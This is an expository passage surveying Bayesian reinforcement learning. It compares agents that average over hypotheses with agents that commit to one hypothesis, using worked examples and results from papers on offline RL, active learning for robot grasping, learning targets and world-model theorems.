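The posterior-mode agent can do worse when A is the less probable world. With learning, the switch-over point becomes L/(L + TG), or 200/(200 + T) in the example. It is 98.5 per cent for three rounds, 67 per cent for 100 and 50 per cent for 200, and it keeps falling as rounds are added. If A has a probability of 40 per cent and there are 1,000 rounds, trying the switch once is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 200 = 280 on average, so the mixture agent tries it. The posterior-mode agent acts on B and stays. Since staying yields 0 in both worlds, it never sees any evidence against B.

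All of this depends on the agent being able to stop after one bad result. The best choice can change if a single switch in B brings a reward of −200 in that round and every later round, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the probability of A is again 99 per cent, switching is worth T in A and −200T in B over T rounds, an average of −1.01T. Switching is better than staying only if the probability of A is above 99.5 per cent, however many rounds there are. The mixture agent therefore never switches and never learns which world it is in. There is a 99 per cent chance that it is giving up a reward of 1 in every round, but its choice is still right given what it believes. Irreversible losses like this, called traps, can also keep an averaging agent from learning in much larger problems.

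Hiding the payoffs until the last round has the same effect on the averages, even if each loss of 200 affects only the round in which it happens. The agent cannot learn from the first switch, so it faces every round as a one-off choice with the probability still at 99 per cent.

| Situation, with A at 99 per cent | Mixture agent | Posterior-mode agent | Frozen-belief averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
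| 1 round | 0 | −1.01 | 0 |
| 2 rounds, payoffs visible | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 100 rounds, payoffs visible | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| 100 rounds, payoffs hidden | 0 | −101 | 0 |
| 100 rounds, lasting penalty | 0 | −101 | 0 |

A large penalty alone therefore doesn't separate the mixture agent from the posterior-mode agent. The posterior-mode agent loses by switching when a bad result comes too late to help, when it can't see the result, or when the damage continues after the agent has stopped. Proposition B.1 is similar to the case where the agent can't see the result, because it compares two policies without memory, which can't use what they see. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the best policy under uncertainty generally depends on the history.

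### An act that is best in neither world

In the first example, the safe act was optimal in world B. Proposition B.2 gives an example with two ways to switch and two equally probable worlds, where the safe act is optimal in neither world.

| World | Probability | Stay | Switch 1 | Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Each switch averages −0.5, so staying is best for a single round, even though one of the switches would do better in whichever world is real. A posterior-mode agent never stays, whatever the probabilities are, because staying is not the best act under any hypothesis. An agent that counts each hypothesis as a vote for the act that is best under it never stays either, for the same reason. Voting worked well for predicting sequences, where every wrong prediction counted as one mistake. It fails here because votes don't reflect how bad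 an act would be if the hypothesis behind it were false. By the switch-over formula, with G = 1 and L = 2, the agent should pick a switch only when one of the worlds is more than two-thirds probable.

As before, the result applies only to policies without memory. An agent that remembers can try switch 1 and change to switch 2 if it loses. This policy is worth T − 1.5 over T rounds, which is better than staying if there are at least two rounds.

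Ghosh and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a picture map or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. In the zoos where it trained, the map is always better because the robot has learned to read those maps, so training for the highest reward there would never teach it to look through the windows. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps.

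Adding some randomness to every policy can do harm, even though acting at random halved the loss in the first example, because it also affects choices where the agent is not uncertain. Their Proposition B.4 shows this. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end of a tree of paths with ten successive forks, and reaching any wrong end sends the agent back to the start. Without memory, the agent does best by tossing a coin at the first fork, where it is uncertain, and then turning the same way at every other fork, so half of its attempts succeed. If it also turns the wrong way with probability 0.1 at each of the other nine forks, only 19 per cent succeed. If it tosses a coin at every fork, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

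### Guessing pictures and playing unfamiliar levels

Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent kept guessing until it was right or had made 20 guesses, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each act in each situation. Because each picture has one correct label, DQN learned one fixed answer per picture. On new pictures, the agent often answered wrongly and then repeated the same answer. It did worse than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked through the labels by elimination, although all three performed equally well on the training pictures.

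For example, suppose an agent thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. Repeating "shirt" averages 4 wrong guesses, because one time in five the picture is a coat and all 20 guesses are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. Here it guesses "shirt" two times in three and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that remembers its first guess can try "shirt" and then "coat", which averages 0.2.

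A posterior-mode agent also proceeds by elimination if its hypotheses are the possible labels. Every mistake carries the same small penalty and rules out one hypothesis, so committing to the most probable label and revising after each failure is optimal. The experiment is therefore evidence against never revising a choice, but it provides little evidence against committing to the most probable hypothesis in itself.

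Their larger experiment used Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels. The agent trains on a limited number of levels and then faces new ones. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about the environment, since many possible rules of the game are consistent with the levels the agent has seen. An episode then amounts to playing in one world drawn from the posterior without being told which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP (a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment whose current state is partly hidden). The mixture agent does best on this problem.

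Exact planning over such hypotheses was out of reach, so they built an approximation called LEEP. It works as follows:

1. It draws four random samples, with replacement, from the training levels. Each sample stands in for one hypothesis about the whole game.
2. It trains one policy on each sample with PPO, a widely used training method, and adds a penalty when a policy departs from the combination of all four.
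3. To combine them, it gives each act the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that the combined policy's average reward is at least the average of what the four policies earn in their own worlds, minus a term that grows with how much they differ from the combined policy. The combined policy therefore does well when each of the four does well in its own world and all four behave alike.

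LEEP and a single PPO agent each trained on 200 levels of each of four games, with five runs per game and the same total amount of play. On new levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less from run to run. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline.

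The ensemble alone explains only part of the improvement. In Maze and Heist, four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP. Averaging the four policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest also did worse. The mixture agent instead averages the reward from each act under every hypothesis, so this result isn't evidence against it. Averaging policies only blends the acts that look best under some hypothesis, and in the example with two switches that blend would never include staying. LEEP is still a rough test of averaging because it uses only four samples, a limitation Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

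### Eating mushrooms on a guess

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014), an older paper, makes a more direct comparison by giving two planners the same statistical model and the same task. The task uses a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, described by 22 features such as colour and smell, of which 51.8 per cent are edible. The agent meets one random mushroom after another and can eat it or leave it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and leaving a mushroom gives 0.

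For a single mushroom, G is 5 and L is 15, so the switch-over point is a 75 per cent chance that it is edible. An agent that knows only the overall share of edible mushrooms would lose 4.64 on average by eating one. A posterior-mode agent would still eat it, because it is more likely to be edible than not. When the chance is between 50 and 75 per cent, acting on the more probable answer leaves the agent worse off on average unless it learns enough from the result to make up for the loss.

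One planner, BAMCP, approximates the mixture agent. It simulates many futures, each with a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and works out how later choices could depend on what each act reveals. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a single hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true. In this task, each hypothesis specifies the result of eating every future mushroom. A Thompson sampler that knew only the overall share would therefore eat about half the mushrooms it met and lose an average of 2.40 per mushroom met.

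Guez and colleagues ran each planner 50 times for 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.97. Starting without any labelled examples, BAMCP earned a positive return, so it did better than leaving every mushroom alone. It did this even though the real mushrooms did not come from the model it was using, so it did not need the truth to be among its hypotheses. Thompson sampling did worse. It improved a great deal when it started with 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms, but BAMCP still did better under the same conditions. A version of Thompson sampling that kept to one sampled hypothesis for about 33 steps did worse than the ordinary version.

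They suspected over-optimism and tested this on artificial tasks drawn from the planners' own model. Each task has three levers that pay 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, and the agent can skip the task for 0. All five payoffs are equally likely at first, so a lever averages −0.8, and an agent using frozen-belief averaging never pulls one. But there is a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one of the three levers looks profitable in a single sampled hypothesis, so the Thompson sampler pulls levers even when every task is different and it can't use the results later. BAMCP explored and made a profit when tasks were similar enough for it to apply what it had learned, and it skipped more tasks as they became less alike.

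This is good evidence that planning for one hypothesis ignores risk, but Thompson sampling is not the same as acting on the posterior mode. Another example from Guez and colleagues shows the difference. A reward is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, and the agent starts in the middle, ten steps from both ends. A Thompson sampler picks an end at random before every step, so it wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. If that end is empty, it walks 20 steps to the other, for an overall average of 110. The mixture agent walks straight to one end and turns round if necessary, which takes 20 steps on average. A posterior-mode agent that always breaks ties in the same way does the same.

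### Bayesian learning from recorded data

The largest recent body of work on this comparison comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour before it acts. The records cover some acts well and others not at all, so many environments fit them equally well. Most methods are conservative, meaning that they penalize acts with little data, and some plan explicitly for the worst environment that fits. In the two-world example, an agent that plans for the worst case stays however improbable world B is, and switches only if B is ruled out. A 2022 paper led by Dibya Ghosh proposed the Bayesian alternative for offline data, which is to keep a posterior over environments and train a policy with memory to maximize average reward. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) starts from the same view and uses learned models to plan after deployment.

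Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, begin with a two-lever machine. One lever pays half the time, and the agent has no data on the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a conservative agent pulls the known lever in all 100 rounds. Their Bayesian agent tries the unknown lever first and then settles on whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the conservative agent if the unknown lever is worse, and clearly more if it is better. Suppose the agent tries the unknown lever ten times and then judges it correctly. If that lever pays 30 per cent of the time, the agent loses 2 payouts on average by trying it. If it pays 70 per cent of the time, the agent gains an average of 20 payouts over the 100 rounds. The example meets all the conditions that favour a trial, since mistakes do little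 harm, the agent sees the results and it has time to use them.

For harder tasks, mostly simulated robots, an algorithm called NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment on the same recorded data and treats them as samples from the posterior. It then trains a policy on imagined runs, each inside one of these models. Short runs worked badly because the algorithm has to estimate the value of everything after a run ends, and without a penalty these estimates became far too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the final estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight in a run of five steps but only 8 per cent in a run of 256. NEUBAY therefore continues a run until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Stopping at a smaller difference, one that a tenth of the recorded data exceed, cut its average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks from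 80.1 to 22.5.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet reported on seven, but it did not beat the conservative methods overall. The best of them averaged 83.6 on the 12 walking and running tasks, and on six maze tasks the best conservative method that also learns a model scored 64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8. Its results depended strongly on the records:

| Records | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
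|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

The switch-over formula may partly explain this pattern. When the recorded behaviour is poor, imitating it is a poor safe act, so an agent can gain more by departing from it. The agent has less to gain if the records are decent but narrow, and in that case its models also contain little information about anything outside them. Ni and colleagues suspect that the limits of their posterior are a cause. The choice of method also varied by task. A penalty for uncertainty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on one dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8, but large penalties lowered its average score.

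They also tested a version of the agent without memory, which cannot learn while it acts. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY scored at all, removing memory reduced its average score from 43.2 to 1.3. On the walking and running tasks, the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on a second set of such tasks it rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. Averaging over environments during training can evidently help even when the agent learns little while acting, but in the mazes nearly all the benefit depended on memory.

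NEUBAY's designers chose two of its settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for an agent that has only the records. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) introduce SOReL, a Bayesian method for choosing an agent's settings and predicting its performance from the records alone. They also prove that the Bayesian agent's average shortfall against an agent that knows the environment shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded steps, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that there is enough data and that the family of models is suitably smooth and contains the true environment. The bound is also proportional to the largest loss the environment allows.

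SOReL's predictions had less than a quarter of the average error of an established method for estimating a policy's value from records. But each prediction is a median over possible environments, which Fellows and colleagues prefer because rare extreme models barely affect it. That would be a serious fault in the two-world example, where the median payoff of one switch is 1 but the mean is −1.01, because the median leaves out the rare possibility that makes switching a mistake. SOReL also reports the spread of the predicted returns, which would show the risk, since the standard deviation of that single payoff is about 20. Fellows and colleagues allow for more cautious summaries such as low quantiles, but even the fifth percentile of the payoff is 1.

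Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should preserve uncertainty whenever the agent will be able to learn after deployment. Their rule is that an agent should try an uncertain act when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss. In the two-world example, that means trying the switch when 0.99T − 2 is positive. They accept that some conservatism may still be needed, and the 2025 work on NEUBAY also recommends restoring penalties where safety is critical. A mixture agent already counts every loss that its hypotheses predict, so the best argument for an extra penalty is that the posterior may be wrong. If the true probability of world B is 1 per cent but the agent's models put it at 0.1 per cent, the agent will switch even for a single round. It is not yet known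 which kinds of records make preserving uncertainty better than training a fixed policy, and few benchmarks measure whether an agent improves from one episode to the next.

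## A robot that learns only what its next act requires

A robot has to pick up an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight positions in a row. Its gripper covers four adjacent positions, and a grasp succeeds if the object is anywhere under it. The robot can decide where to grasp after one yes/no test of whether the object is in the left half. Finding the exact position would take three such tests, which cut eight possibilities to four, then two, then one.

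If a successful grasp earns a reward of 1, the first test raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, and further tests add nothing. The mixture agent would therefore give up to 0.5 of reward for the first test and nothing for a second. A posterior-mode agent never gives up reward for a test, and a test may not help it even when no reward is deducted. Suppose the answer is "left half", and the agent breaks the four-way tie in favour of position 4. It rates the four grasps that cover position 4 as equally good, but their real chances of success are 100, 75, 50 and 25 per cent. An agent that averages over the four remaining positions picks the grasp that is certain to succeed.

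### Choosing tests that settle the act

The robot could also ask two other questions that halve the number of possibilities.

| Test | Positions left after each answer | Uncertainty removed | Best grasp then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half or right half? | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Odd or even? | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 bit | 50% |
| First or second pair of its half? | 1, 2, 5, 6 or 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1 bit | 50% |

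If the robot runs the second and third tests, it is left with two positions four apart, such as 1 and 5, and no grasp covers both. It has removed two of its three bits of uncertainty but is no better at grasping than before. A common method called generalized binary search picks the test that splits the probability most evenly, so it ranks these three tests equally.

In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) present a method that chooses tests by how much they help the agent decide what to do. The decision region of an act is the set of hypotheses under which the act works. The agent tests until a single region contains every hypothesis that is still possible. The act for that region will then work whichever of those hypotheses is true, so the agent can stop testing even if thousands remain. In 2010, Golovin, Krause and Ray had solved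 the case in which regions don't overlap. Regions often overlap in practice, because a robot can usually push the same button in several ways.

Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, works as follows:

1. It groups together hypotheses for which exactly the same acts work.
2. It lists every combination of k groups for which no single act works, and weights each combination by the product of the groups' probabilities. A group may appear more than once in a combination.
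3. For each available test, it calculates how much of this weight the result would remove on average.
4. It runs the test that removes the most, discards the hypotheses that the result rules out, and repeats.
5. It stops when no combinations are left. Javdani and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when some act works for all the remaining hypotheses.

The two grasps, 1–4 and 5–8, divide the eight positions into two groups, each with probability 1/2. The groups form one conflicting pair with a weight of 1/4. The left–right test removes all of this weight. Either of the other tests halves the probability of both groups and leaves a weight of 1/16, so the algorithm runs the left–right test first.

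Comparing hypotheses in pairs is not always enough. Suppose one act works for hypotheses A and B, a second for B and C, and a third for A and C. Every pair has an act in common, but no act works for all three, so an algorithm that compared only pairs would stop too early, and k has to be 3. In general, a large enough k is one more than the smaller of two numbers, the largest number of acts that work for any one hypothesis and the largest number of groups in any region.

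On average, the algorithm needs at most k · ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best possible strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the expected weight a given test removes never increases as the agent gathers evidence. For the eight positions, the factor is 5.2, although the algorithm finds the best strategy there. Guaranteeing a factor much better than logarithmic is NP-hard even when regions don't overlap, so no fast method for doing so is known or expected.

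### Finding a button by touch

Javdani and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot hand that had to push the button of a microwave oven without knowing exactly where the oven was. They drew 2,000 hypotheses about its location and gave the robot 50 possible pushes. Each push worked for some of the locations, and up to six pushes worked for the same location. To learn more, the robot could choose among 150 guarded moves, in which the hand moves along a path until it touches something.

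In 1,000 runs over ten random set-ups, two or three touches were usually enough to find a push that would work for every location not yet ruled out. Singling out one of 2,000 equally likely locations would take about 11 yes/no questions. The guarantee is very loose by comparison, because with k = 7 and 2,000 equally likely hypotheses it allows 54 times the best possible number of tests.

The algorithm clearly needed fewer touches than generalized binary search, even when that search also stopped as soon as one push was sure to work. But a much simpler rule did just as well. It looks only one test ahead and picks the test after which the best push is expected to have the highest chance of working. Javdani and colleagues attribute this result to the short sequences of touches, and their other experiment supports that explanation. The task in that experiment was to find a film of the right kind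 among 1,682 by repeatedly asking which of two films was closer to what the user wanted.

| Method | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge Cutting | 6.7 questions | 5.3 questions |
| Generalized binary search, stopping early | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Looking one question ahead | 10.3 | 8.8 |

An agent that looks only one question ahead undervalues a question whose answer helps only in combination with a later one. Javdani and colleagues point out that planning through every possible sequence of questions would solve the problem perfectly but is intractable.

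The method assumes that each hypothesis fixes the result of every test, which is rarely true with real sensors. Its running time grows exponentially with k, and on the film data it rose from 0.026 seconds at k = 2 to almost two minutes at k = 5. The algorithm also keeps testing until it is certain that a push will work, even if one push already works for 99 per cent of the remaining probability. The mixture agent instead weighs the effort of another test against what it could lose in the other one per cent of cases. When a failed push does little harm, a robot that follows the algorithm wastes tests.

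### Counting the bits that an act requires

In the eight-position task, the robot has 3 bits of uncertainty about the environment but needs only 1 bit to choose a grasp. Suppose the room also contained 1,000 lamps, each on or off at random, with no effect on the object. Identifying the environment would then take 1,003 bits, but choosing a grasp would still take 1 bit.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of agent design on this gap. An agent that knows it is playing one of 1,024 arcade games needs at most 10 bits to find out which. A robot that might have to work in any physical setting would need an enormous or infinite number of bits, more than any agent could store. Lu and colleagues therefore separate two design choices. The learning target is the information the agent seeks, and the environment proxy is a simplified stand-in for the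 environment that determines what the agent remembers. For example, an agent learning a video game might keep only what helps it estimate the value of each act, which is a tiny part of the information in the images.

Some measures of difficulty are still based on full identification of the environment. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) defines the information horizon as the worst-case number of steps before the agent has identified its environment. Planning is easy after that, because the mixture agent's policy matches the optimal policy for the true environment. The information horizon is a valid limit on how far ahead the agent has to consider its own learning, but it can be too high. The robot would need at least three steps to identify the object's position, although nothing it could learn after the first step would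 change its grasp.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent choose its own learning target. The target is an act that may depend on the environment, and the agent picks the one that minimizes

I(environment; target act) + β · E[(best reward − target act's reward)²]

The first term is the number of bits about the environment that the agent needs to determine the target act. The second is the average squared loss from taking that act instead of the best one, multiplied by a constant β that the designer chooses. The target never requires more bits than the best act and often requires fewer. If the robot's left–right sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and a robot that trusts it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. No source of information can achieve that success rate with fewer bits. This target minimizes the sum when β is about 3.2, and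 a larger β makes the agent seek a more reliable answer.

Arumugam and Van Roy also bound how much the agent loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best act. For any target act, the expected loss is at most

2 · √(Γ · T · I) + 2 · T · ε

where I is the number of bits that the target requires, ε is the square root of its average squared loss per round, and Γ is an upper limit on the squared loss that the agent accepts for each bit it gains. The first term is the cost of learning the target, which grows with the square root of time. The second is the cost of settling for it, which grows in proportion to time. As far as the bound goes, a rough target is therefore worth most when time is short.

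The experiments used machines with up to 250 levers of unknown average payout. In each round, the agent draws 64 hypotheses from its posterior, recalculates the target, and picks each act with the probability that it is the target. With β near zero, the agent acts at random. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) notes that this takes no learning but usually earns much less. With a very large β, the agent behaves like Thompson sampling, which seeks the best act. With some values in between, it found the best lever faster than Thompson sampling did. This is possible because an agent still ends up with the best lever if its tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best lever and the second best. These results cover only tasks in which an act has no delayed consequences.

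### When a few bits cost a lot

An agent may need many pulls to learn a few bits. Suppose a machine has a million levers whose fixed payouts are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 in random order, and the agent sees the exact payout of each lever it pulls. Finding the best lever takes 20 bits, while finding any lever in the top one per cent takes only 6.6. But the agent still has to pull about 100 levers on average to find one of those, because most pulls rule out only one lever.

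Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the number of bits to learn and the loss per bit move in opposite directions. Each episode starts in a random one of A rooms. The agent has A acts, exactly one of which earns a reward in each room. Under one prior, the same act is right in every room, and it is equally likely to be any of the A acts. Under the other, the right act is drawn separately for each room and is equally likely to be the first or the second. The table shows the case of 64 rooms and 64 acts, for an agent that uses Thompson sampling with a new draw in each episode.

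| | One act is right in every room | Each room has its own right act |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that the agent lacks | 6 | 64 |
| Average gain from the first attempt | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |
| Average failures before it knows every right act | 31.5 | 32 |

The agent lacks over ten times as many bits under the second prior as under the first, but it fails almost equally often under both. This comparison doesn't separate knowing the best act from knowing the environment, because in this example knowing the right acts amounts to knowing the whole environment.

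A standard proof technique bounds the agent's loss over K episodes by √(K · Γ · H), where H is the number of bits the agent lacks and Γ measures the loss per bit. Under either prior, Γ · H is of order A. A proof meant to hold for every prior might use the largest Γ and the largest H, but these come from different priors, and their product is of order A²/log A. Goo and Hong show that the resulting bound is too large by a factor that grows roughly as √(A/log A). The technique remains valid for any single prior, but H predicts the agent's loss only together with Γ under that same prior.

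Their main theorem takes a different route. It also concerns Thompson sampling with one draw per episode. With S states, A acts and H steps per episode (H no longer counts bits here), the agent's expected loss over K episodes is of order

√(S · A · H³ · K)

apart from logarithmic factors and a further term that hardly grows with K. This holds for any prior, however strongly it links one part of the environment to another. No method can guarantee slower growth for all priors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

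The first step of the proof shows why the agent doesn't need to identify the environment. Given the history, the sampled environment and the true one have the same probability distribution. The best expected reward in the sampled environment therefore equals, on average, the best expected reward in the true one. So the agent's expected loss is the average difference between the reward its policy would get in the sampled environment and the reward it gets in the true one. Mistakes about states that the policy never visits don't add to this loss. The result depends on starting afresh in each episode, which limits the loss a wrong sample can cause.

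### Agents that can do many things

The robot has had only one task so far. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with enough different abilities must learn much of its environment. The paper defines a world model as the approximate probability of each next state after each act in each state.

Their agent accepts goals such as "reach the charging point, then press the button". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Suppose the agent follows a policy without randomness and, for every goal of depth up to n, succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition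 probability P, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent on goals of depth 10,001, its behavior reveals P to within 0.023.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an agent might face a lever that pays with probability 0.3. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent presses one of two switches. If it presses the left-hand switch, it succeeds if at most k pulls pay. If it presses the right-hand one, it succeeds if more than k pay. A perfect agent presses the right-hand switch for every k up to 29 and the left-hand one from 30 upwards, so the value of k at which it changes switches shows that the lever pays about 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent may change a little too early or too late, which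 causes the error in this estimate. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only n such goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

The result does not cover short-sighted agents. If an agent has to achieve every goal with its next act, even a perfect policy gives no useful information about the probabilities. For example, an agent that chooses the better of two levers behaves the same way whether they pay out 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent.

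The recovered model can also miss rare events. If an act has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the error for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning that the accident is possible. This weakens the result where it would be most useful, since a rare but large penalty can change which act is best, as in the example with two possible worlds.

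Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a random environment with 20 states and five acts. With more training, their agent could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem. The error fell this way even though the agent failed completely at some goals, a case in which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options of every either-or goal would achieve at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. He also shows that simpler goals reveal more. Suppose the agent must choose between trying for a run of payouts and trying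 for a run of blanks. If it prefers three blanks in a row to one payout, but one payout to four blanks in a row, the lever must pay between 27.6 and 31.8 per cent of the time. With goals like these, if the agent never acts at random, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

### One task or many

These theorems are compatible with the grasping robot, because each either-or goal has its own decision regions. For k = 29, the right switch depends only on whether the lever pays more or less than about 30 per cent of the time, so an agent with only this goal needs at most one bit about the lever. Changing k moves the boundary, and the boundaries for all values of k divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of about one hundredth. An agent that chooses correctly for every k must know the payout rate to about that precision.

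The same thing happens with the eight positions if the robot gets three jobs, each depending on the answer to a different question from the first table. Each job alone needs one bit. The decision region of a plan for all three is the overlap of their three regions, which is a single position, so the robot has to identify the position exactly. If all three jobs depended on the left–right question, one bit would still be enough.

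How much the robot must learn therefore depends on how differently its tasks divide up the possible environments, not simply on how many tasks there are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose, not every detail. The 1,000 lamps stay irrelevant until the robot gets a task that involves them. Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the whole state has a similar limit. It uses goals about the true state, which an agent can achieve without noticing that it has. He notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can act optimally without knowing the underlying environment. Coping with changes to the environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and colleagues show that it can require knowing which of two linked variables causes the other, which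 an agent in a fixed environment never has to find out.

The timing of the tests also matters. In the either-or goals, the agent's first act settles which option it has chosen, so it must already know the payout rate and can't pull the lever a few times before deciding. A robot that hears its task first and can test with little effort before acting has a much easier problem, because it can leave each bit unlearned until a task requires it.

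## A gridworld with a hidden reward

An agent starts in the top left corner of a small maze. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a large reward, but it looks like any other empty tile, so the agent has to search for it. The agent can plan with an average over all the places where the dispenser might be, or pick one place and act as if the dispenser were there. When Aslanides and colleagues compared the two strategies in such a maze in 2017, the agent that picked one place did better. This result is compatible with a 2002 theorem, which implies that the averaging agent eventually does as well as an agent that knows the maze. The theorem is about very long runs, while the experiment used one maze and approximate planning.

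### If any policy can learn, the mixture agent can

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward per step approaches what an agent that knew the environment would earn. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the mixture agent is too. The only other conditions are that the class is finite or countably infinite and that every environment in it has a prior weight above zero.

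The proof takes a few lines. Let D(π, ν) be the shortfall of policy π in environment ν, meaning the best possible expected total reward over m steps minus the total that π can expect. A shortfall is never negative. Let π* be the mixture agent's policy, π any other policy and μ the true environment. Then

w(μ) · D(π*, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · D(π*, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · D(π, ν)

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The second follows from linearity. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses, and π* has the highest value in the mixture, so it also has the lowest average shortfall. Dividing by w(μ) gives

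D(π*, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ w(ν) · D(π, ν)

Let π be self-optimizing. Its shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, so the weighted average on the right, divided by m, also goes to zero. This holds even in an infinite class, because finitely many environments carry nearly all the weight and the rest can't add much when rewards are bounded. The mixture agent's shortfall per step must therefore go to zero too.

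This argument doesn't use the agent's posterior beliefs, so the mixture agent can reach the best possible average reward without ever identifying its environment.

The guarantee weakens by the factor 1/w(μ), and sometimes the agent does lose that much. In an earlier example, an agent gave "zeros forever" a prior of 0.99 and "ones forever" a prior of 0.01, and saw a symbol only if it bet on a 1, winning or losing 1. One sensible policy is to bet once and continue only after a win. Its shortfall is 1 if the symbols are zeros and 0 if they are ones, for a prior-weighted average of 0.99. The mixture agent's shortfall in the world of ones is therefore at most 0.99/0.01 = 99. With 99 rounds, trying the bet and never betting have the same expected reward, and an agent that breaks the tie by never betting falls short by exactly 99 if the symbols are ones.

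With more than 99 rounds, the mixture agent bets, and its shortfall drops to 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The posterior-mode agent never bets, no matter how many rounds there are, and no theorem like Hutter's applies to it.

### Where the theorem applies

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Bandits (machines with several levers) and classification tasks are special cases.

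Hutter shows that a self-optimizing policy exists for this class by describing a simple one. The agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the environment, and then follows the policy that is optimal for that estimate. With a million steps, it explores for 10,000 and loses at most 1 per cent of the reward by doing so. Its estimates are off by roughly 1/√10,000, or another 1 per cent. The shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3).

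This policy commits to a single estimate, but only after exploring. The theorem is therefore an argument only against commitment by an agent that has no reason to test its choice.

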